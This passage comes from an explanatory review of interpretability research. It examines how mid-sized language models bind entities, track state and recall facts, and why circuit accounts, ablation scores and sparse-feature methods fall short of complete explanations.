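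To test each circuit, they replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages and counted an answer as correct if the right object outranked the other objects in the prompt. Guessing among three objects therefore succeeds about a third of the time. The table also gives the right object's average lead in logits:

| Model | Heads in circuit | Accuracy: full model | Accuracy: circuit | Accuracy: random heads | Lead: full model | Lead: circuit |
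|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 38 of 672 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 8.87 | 2.76 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83 of 768 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 17.83 | 14.10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42 of 672 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.84 | 2.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 of 1,024 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 4.72 | 3.70 |

The accuracy of 0.89 makes the Gemma-2-9B circuit look more complete than it is, since its lead is less than a third of the full model's. The circuits for Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B keep about four fifths of their full models' leads.

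The clearest evidence that some heads control which position the model retrieves from comes from copying only their attention patterns, the weights a head gives to each position. The researchers reversed the order of the boxes in a second prompt, so that the answer was the first object in the text instead of the second. They then copied the Group B attention patterns at the final colon from this prompt into the original one, which raised the logit of "rabbit", the first object in the original, by 6.79. In a control, the second prompt had different objects (such as an egg) in the same order, and copying its patterns raised the logit of "egg" by only 0.26. The control was unlikely to show a large effect, because attention weights do not contain the objects themselves, but the increase for "rabbit" does show that these heads redirect retrieval.

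Group B also had this routing role in Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B, but not in Llama-3.2-3B. The two families differ in how the heads find the right position. As the earlier section on binding IDs described, shifting either the queries or the keys redirected attention in Gemma-2-9B, while in the Llama models only shifting the keys had a clear effect. In both families, the keys at the objects affected the answer much more than the keys at the box labels. In Llama-3.1-8B, shifting the keys at the box labels moved attention but changed the logits by only −0.02, whereas shifting the keys at the objects changed them by 2.70. In Gemma-2-9B, the changes were 0.04 and 4.35.

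### Late gathering and models trained to track state

Late gathering suits language models. The tokens before the question cannot contain information about which box the question will name, and the model can attend to any earlier sentence once the question arrives. Training on ordinary text rewards predicting the next word, which rarely requires tracking the state of every object in a scene.

Models trained specifically to track state behave differently. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained small models, mostly Pythia-160M, on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. The models had to give the order of the objects after every rearrangement. They combined neighbouring rearrangements in a tree, and the researchers found no sign that they simulated the sequence one step at a time. Each layer doubles the number of rearrangements combined,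 so layer l covers 2^l of them. Eight rearrangements take three layers, and 100 take seven.

Some models first worked out whether the rearrangements together amounted to an odd or an even number of swaps, which ruled out half of the possible final orders. They then used a similar tree to find the right order among the rest. Models that used only the tree generally did better on longer sequences.

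Neither kind of model updates the state step by step. The small trained models build it up across layers, but Tang and colleagues found no such build-up in CodeLlama-13B or Llama-3.1-70B. They suspect the difference comes from the prompts. In the box task, the possible answers appear in the text and the operations name the objects they affect, so a model can succeed partly by retrieval. The training goal also differs, because the small models had to produce the full state after every step. The results from the small models show that a transformer can learn to compute a state before anyone asks for it, but not that pretrained models do so. Li and colleagues leave open whether these mechanisms apply to situations described in ordinary language.

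Swaps resemble the rearrangement task more closely, since they do not name objects. But only one swap affects the answer in Oh and Demberg's prompts, so the model never has to combine several. Late gathering seems to have difficulty with longer sequences. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) compares sequences in which variables only receive new values with sequences that also swap variables. A model can answer the first kind by finding the latest value, but for the second it may have to follow a value through many swaps. With five answers to choose from, two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 were right about 90% of the time on the first kind and did no better than chance on the second, at every length from eight changes upwards. GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash also did well on the first kind, but fell to chance on the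 second when the inputs reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

Stories are easier for models. Drożdż and Heilbron gave models short narratives in which people carry objects between places, and compared the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect location for one object. Pythia's accuracy rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion, compared with 79.3% for people choosing between answers. The task is to locate an object rather than list what a box contains, so the last sentence about the object may often be enough. A model can score well without keeping a full picture of the scene.

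A result from Dai and Fan (2026), *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, complicates the case for pure late gathering. They gave gemma-4-26b, which is larger than the mid-sized models, histories of two swaps among four objects. Without changing the text, they replaced the internal states at the last swap with those from a history whose first swap was different. The model's reported locations moved towards the other history's outcome in 28% to 59% of questions, depending on the condition, compared with 13% to 39% after a sham edit. The tokens of the second swap therefore seem to carry some of the result of the first, as incremental tracking would predict, though the ranges overlap. When the model had to answer immediately, its tracking broke down from three swaps onwards. When it could reason in writing first, it re-read the history and undid the edit in 38 of 39 cases.

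## Why none of these accounts is complete from input to output

The table compares five of the accounts described so far with what an end-to-end account would require.

| Account | Every type of component explained | Making of each representation explained | Model's errors covered | Backup components covered | Valid beyond the prompts studied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment and extraction (GPT-2 XL, GPT-J) | Partly: attention and MLPs, but in blocks of whole layers | Partly: early MLPs supply related words, by an unknown computation | No: correct answers only, though later work sorted errors into two types | No | Partly: short factual statements; some other models rely on early attention |
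| Binding IDs (LLaMA-30b and others) | No: activations only | No: origin of the IDs left open | No | No | Partly: several tasks, but not a multiple-choice one |
| Three retrieval mechanisms (nine models) | No: one whole vector at the last position | Partly: the sources of the three signals, but not the parts that compute them | Partly: blurred position explains mix-ups between neighbours | No | Mostly: up to ten tasks, and lists padded with filler text |
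| Entity-tracking circuit (Llama-7B) | No: attention heads only | Partly: how place in the list travels, but not how the model works it out | No | Tested, and incomplete | Partly: fine-tuned versions use it too, but in one prompt format |
| Swap circuit (four models) | No: attention heads only | Partly: source of the original binding unclear | No | No | Partly: more boxes and an irrelevant extra swap |

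The columns for errors and backups have the fewest entries. Researchers usually select prompts that the model answers correctly, which excludes its errors from the analysis. Combining the five accounts would not fill the gaps, because they describe different models on different prompts. Prakash and colleagues were interested in how binding IDs interact with their circuit but left this to later work. Oh and Demberg looked for the IDs inside attention heads and found clear support in one of four models.

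### Narrow questions and coarse units

One explanation is that few researchers attempted a complete account. Feng and Steinhardt set out to explain only how activations store a pairing, and Prakash and colleagues only how information moves between tokens. This explains many of the gaps in the table, but researchers with wider aims also fell short. Wang and colleagues described their GPT-2 small study as, to their knowledge, the largest end-to-end attempt of its kind, and their own tests pointed to remaining gaps. Google DeepMind's researchers tried to explain a single lookup at the level of individual neurons and mostly failed.

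The units of analysis may also be too coarse. The entity-tracking circuit in Llama-7B consists of 67 different heads, which contain about 0.14 billion of the model's 6.7 billion parameters, or 2%. Prakash and colleagues' explanation covers only these heads, but they tested the circuit with every MLP intact. The MLPs contain about 4.3 billion parameters, roughly two thirds of the model.

Coarse units can also hide parts that work against each other. If one head in a layer raises the logit of the right answer, "apple", by 3 and another lowers it by 2, an analysis of the whole layer shows only a net increase of 1. The account of the three retrieval mechanisms has a similar problem, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues identified them by replacing the entire vector at the last position.

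The objection to this explanation is that researchers can already study smaller units, but doing so has not yet solved the problem. Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer, or about 352,000 in total. A researcher who moves from layers to neurons has to work out what each neuron does, which is hard if a neuron does several unrelated things.

### Neurons that mix features

A model can represent more features than it has neurons, as long as only a few are active at once. Each feature has its own pattern across many neurons, and the patterns overlap slightly. This is called superposition, and it means that a single neuron takes part in many features. The neuron in Pythia-2.8B that responds to baseball players and also to the word "External" may be an example. Superposition makes it unclear how to divide a network into parts. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues gave this as their reason for analysing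 whole layers in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), though they thought layers were probably too coarse.

Sparse features are the main attempt at a better unit. A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP layer that receives the same input, switches on a few out of many thousands of features, and adds up one fixed vector for each active feature:

MLP output = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + ... + error

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i, dᵢ is its fixed vector, and the error is what the substitute does not reproduce. Training pushes most strengths to zero, in the hope that each remaining feature has one recognisable meaning.

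In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can also write to later layers. When they used it to replace all the MLPs in an 18-layer model, the top prediction matched the original model's in about half of cases. To study a single prompt, they therefore add back the error, which is the difference between the MLPs' output and the transcoder's, and copy the attention weights from the original run. The resulting graph shows which features influenced the answer on that prompt, but it doesn't explain the error or why each head attended where it did.

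Graphs with fixed attention weights do not explain how the model computes those weights. This omission is serious for entity binding because most of what the circuit studies found concerns that computation. In Llama-7B, for example, Group B supplies the position in the list and Group A uses it to find the object.

Anthropic, the company behind this work, released tools in 2025 that apply the method to open models, beginning with Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, both below the mid-sized range. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report that the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

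Superposition may matter less than these difficulties suggest. Arora and colleagues found neuron circuits about as sparse as circuits built from sparse features. Neurons are the model's own parts, so using them leaves no reconstruction error, but researchers still have to explain what the neurons compute together.

### Components that take over

McGrath and colleagues found behaviour like that of GPT-2 small's backup heads when they studied factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, whose weights are not public. Their 1,209 prompts came from CounterFact, which Geva and colleagues also used.

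They measured the importance of each layer at the last position in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced with outputs from 15 other prompts and all later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large because removing a layer also deprives later layers of its output.

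The difference arises because later layers compensate:

fall in the logit = direct effect − compensation

Suppose a layer adds 2.0 to the logit of "Apple". Removing it would lower the logit by 2.0 if later layers did not compensate. If they restore 1.4, the logit falls by only 0.6, and the layer looks less than a third as important as it was. In the middle layers of the 7-billion-parameter model, compensation restored about 70% of the loss.

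Two kinds of component were responsible for the compensation. Some later attention layers increased their contribution, as layer 20 did when the researchers removed layer 18. They named this the hydra effect. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the top answer, also lowered it less. At layer 23 of 32, where the direct effect predicted 92% of the variation in the compensation, almost all of the response came from these MLPs. "Backup" is therefore a misleading name for part of the effect, because these MLPs suppress the answer less rather than doing the work of the removed layer.

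In an extraction event, an attention layer's output ranks the answer first, but a later MLP may partly undo that contribution, so these events can overstate the layer's role in recall. Attention knockout can instead understate how much the model normally relies on the blocked information, because later layers may make up for its loss.

It is unclear why models develop this spare capacity. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training technique that encourages it by switching off random parts of the network. The Chinchilla model shows the same effect but was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary. McGrath and colleagues guess that training sometimes breaks components, which would also encourage spare capacity, but they did not test this.

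Backups make a complete account larger, but they need not make it impossible. Compensation was only partial, so removing an important layer usually still has a measurable effect. Researchers can also add the backups to the circuit. Prakash and colleagues ran the completeness test on Goat-7B's circuit of 175 heads as well as on Llama-7B's circuit of 72. The table gives the difference in accuracy between the full model and the circuit after the same heads are removed from both:

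| Heads removed | Difference in Llama-7B (72 heads) | Difference in Goat-7B (175 heads) |
|---|---|---|
| Random subsets of the circuit | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Group A | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Group B | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Group C | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Group D | 0.12 | 0.01 |

The larger circuit closes the gaps for Groups B and D but not for Group A, whose heads fetch the object. The comparison is imperfect because the models differ and because removing a group from the larger circuit removes more heads. No one has searched for the worst possible set of heads to remove from either circuit.

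### Mechanisms that mix differently in each context

An account based on one kind of prompt may describe only one of several mechanisms. Gur-Arieh and colleagues measured how well each mechanism alone predicts Gemma-2-2B's answers in lists of 20 groups. On their scale from 0 to 1, the lexical mechanism alone scored 0.48 when the answer came last in its group and 0.12 when it came first. The reflexive mechanism alone scored 0.20 and 0.55. Giving every group the same probability scored 0.49 and 0.44, so each mechanism alone did much worse than this uniform baseline in one of the two positions.

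Accounts of recall have a similar problem. The balance between the two routes by which a year affects an answer differs between political offices and sports teams, and models can reach the same fact through different sets of layers.

However, a mixture can vary and still follow a rule. For a given position of the answer within its group, the formula of Gur-Arieh and colleagues has 44 fitted numbers: 20 lexical weights, 20 reflexive weights and four for the positional curve. With these, it closely describes 8,000 averaged distributions. When the researchers replaced the fitted positional curve with the pattern measured in the model, the score rose by only 0.01 to 0.02, so a better formula of this kind could improve the score only slightly.

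The formula doesn't explain where those 44 numbers come from. Some heads or MLPs must strengthen the lexical signal when the answer comes last, but the paper does not identify them. The mixing is a reason to test more kinds of prompt, but completing the account from input to output still requires finding these components.

### Scores that depend on the test

Circuit scores are an unreliable guide to how much of an account is missing. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders list six choices behind every ablation test, such as whether to remove whole components or single connections, and what to put in their place. They compared seven well-known studies and found that no two made the same choices.

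Miller and colleagues then rescored the GPT-2 small circuit. It had originally recovered 87% of the full model's lead for the right name, but under other reasonable choices of scoring method the figure rose above 100% or fell below 0%. Wang and colleagues had defined the circuit by its connections but tested it by removing whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead removed connections at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%.

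The circuit's score also depends on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the full model's lead is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's lead is 3 and 2. Both leads average 2.5, so comparing the averages gives a recovery of 100%. The circuit recovers 75% on the first prompt and 200% on the second, so averaging the percentages gives 137.5%. On the real data, averaging the percentages also gave much higher scores than comparing the averages.

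The scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit does the task faithfully on average but not on many individual prompts.

The swap circuits are another example. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuit looks complete when measured by accuracy, with a faithfulness of 1.00. But its faithfulness is 2.76 when measured by the right object's average lead, which indicates that it lacks parts that work against the right answer in the intact model.

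Even without measurement error, whether a component belongs in a circuit can depend on how researchers ablate it. One example is a tiny transformer whose designers compiled its weights from a short program instead of training it. The program reports what share of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Replacing its activations with those from another input changes nothing, so by that test the connection is not part of the circuit. But the model fails when the activations are replaced with zeros, so by that test it is. Both results are correct for their own tests, and Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts alone does not determine the best circuit.

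A circuit can be complete for a precisely stated question, but a single complete circuit is less likely than the idea of reverse-engineering suggests. In the compiled models, three automatic search methods recovered the known circuit perfectly once the researchers used the same ablation to define it and to search for it. For GPT-2 small, Miller and colleagues recommend ablating with zeros if the circuit should include the decision to output a name at all, and with averages if it should only choose between names.

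Unreliable scores also don't invalidate every result. Llama-7B's circuit scored 0.66 while random circuits of the same size scored 0.00, and changing the ablation method is unlikely to reverse a difference that large. The scores are least useful near the top of the scale, such as for deciding whether a circuit that scores 0.89 is nearly complete. Later work by Geng and colleagues supports this, finding that a higher score often fails to identify the circuit that agrees better with the model.

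### Whether size is the obstacle

Accounts of small models are also incomplete, so size is not the main problem. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and 144 attention heads, few enough to test one by one, but its circuit failed the worst-case completeness test. The textbook explanation of induction fell well short even in the two-layer model described in the first section.

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied how Chinchilla 70B, which is more than 500 times larger than GPT-2 small, answers multiple-choice questions. The standard methods still worked at this scale. By projecting components' outputs onto the vocabulary, examining attention patterns and patching activations, they identified a small set of heads and MLPs that produce the answer. For the heads that pick the correct letter, they could compress the queries, keys and values into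 far fewer dimensions without losing performance on ordinary questions.

The compressed queries and keys partly represented "the Nth item in a list", similar to the list position that binding studies found in smaller models. But when the researchers replaced the usual labels with random letters, list position explained only part of what the heads do. Binding studies found a similar limit, where list position explains binding in short lists but other signals are also needed in longer ones. The change in prompts caused the failure here, and there is no sign that model size did.

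Larger models do take more compute to study, though the amount is modest for work on attention heads. Oh and Demberg's most compute-intensive experiment, tracing the swap circuit through the 768 heads of Gemma-3-12B, took about 16 hours on one graphics processor. A larger model may even be easier to study if it does the task reliably. Gemma-2-9B answered every swap question correctly, while Llama-7B failed a third of the box questions, so its errors mix with the signal researchers are trying to trace.

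The Chinchilla study suggests that model size has an indirect effect, by leading researchers to ask narrower questions. Lieberum and colleagues examined how the model selects the letter that matches the correct answer, but not how it determines which answer is correct. That earlier step is factual recall, which nobody has explained neuron by neuron for any model covered in this article.

### Whether to aim for a complete account

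Researchers disagree about whether to keep trying to fully reverse-engineer models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which produced the neuron-level study of athletes, moved away from that goal in 2025, partly because of a practical test. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) found in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* that simple linear probes detected harmful intent in users' messages better than classifiers built on sparse features. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

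In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) argue that full reverse-engineering has made less progress than they had hoped. They argue that researchers should start with a concrete problem, try the simplest method first, and measure progress on tasks where they can check whether they succeeded. On this view, an incomplete account is good enough if it helps with the problem.

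Research on recall and binding offers some evidence that incomplete explanations can be useful. Tang and colleagues never found the circuit for removing an object from a box, but they correctly predicted new failures from their partial account. Venhoff and colleagues used the idea of early enrichment to develop a partial repair for vision-language models that recognise a subject too late.

Partial accounts can also mislead. Causal tracing, which seemed to show where GPT-J stores a fact, turned out to be almost useless for choosing which layer to edit. Llama-7B keeps about a third of its entity-tracking accuracy without the seven Group B heads, although the circuit implies that removing them would switch off entity tracking. A partial account is therefore not enough for purposes that depend on the model having no other route, such as ruling out a dangerous ability.

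In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the larger aim of understanding how networks really work. Gao argues that such an understanding would help people diagnose problems they had not thought to test for, and would be more likely than a collection of useful tricks to carry over to future models.

Completeness alone can't be the goal, however. A copy of all 6.7 billion weights of Llama-7B would be faithful and complete but would explain nothing. Miller and colleagues cite an earlier proposal that the best circuits balance faithfulness and completeness against simplicity. The dispute is about whether a description of a pretrained model can be both short enough to understand and complete enough to rely on. Nobody has produced one for recall and binding in mid-sized models, so the pragmatic view has the better record so far.

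Gao's own group has tried changing the models instead. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, trained small transformers with nearly all of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. On simple Python tasks, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar ability, and the researchers could explain some of them in full. The sparse models need far more computing power than ordinary models to reach the same ability. The group has early results on using them to interpret ordinary models, but has not shown that a model like Llama-7B recalls facts or binds entities the way the sparse models do.
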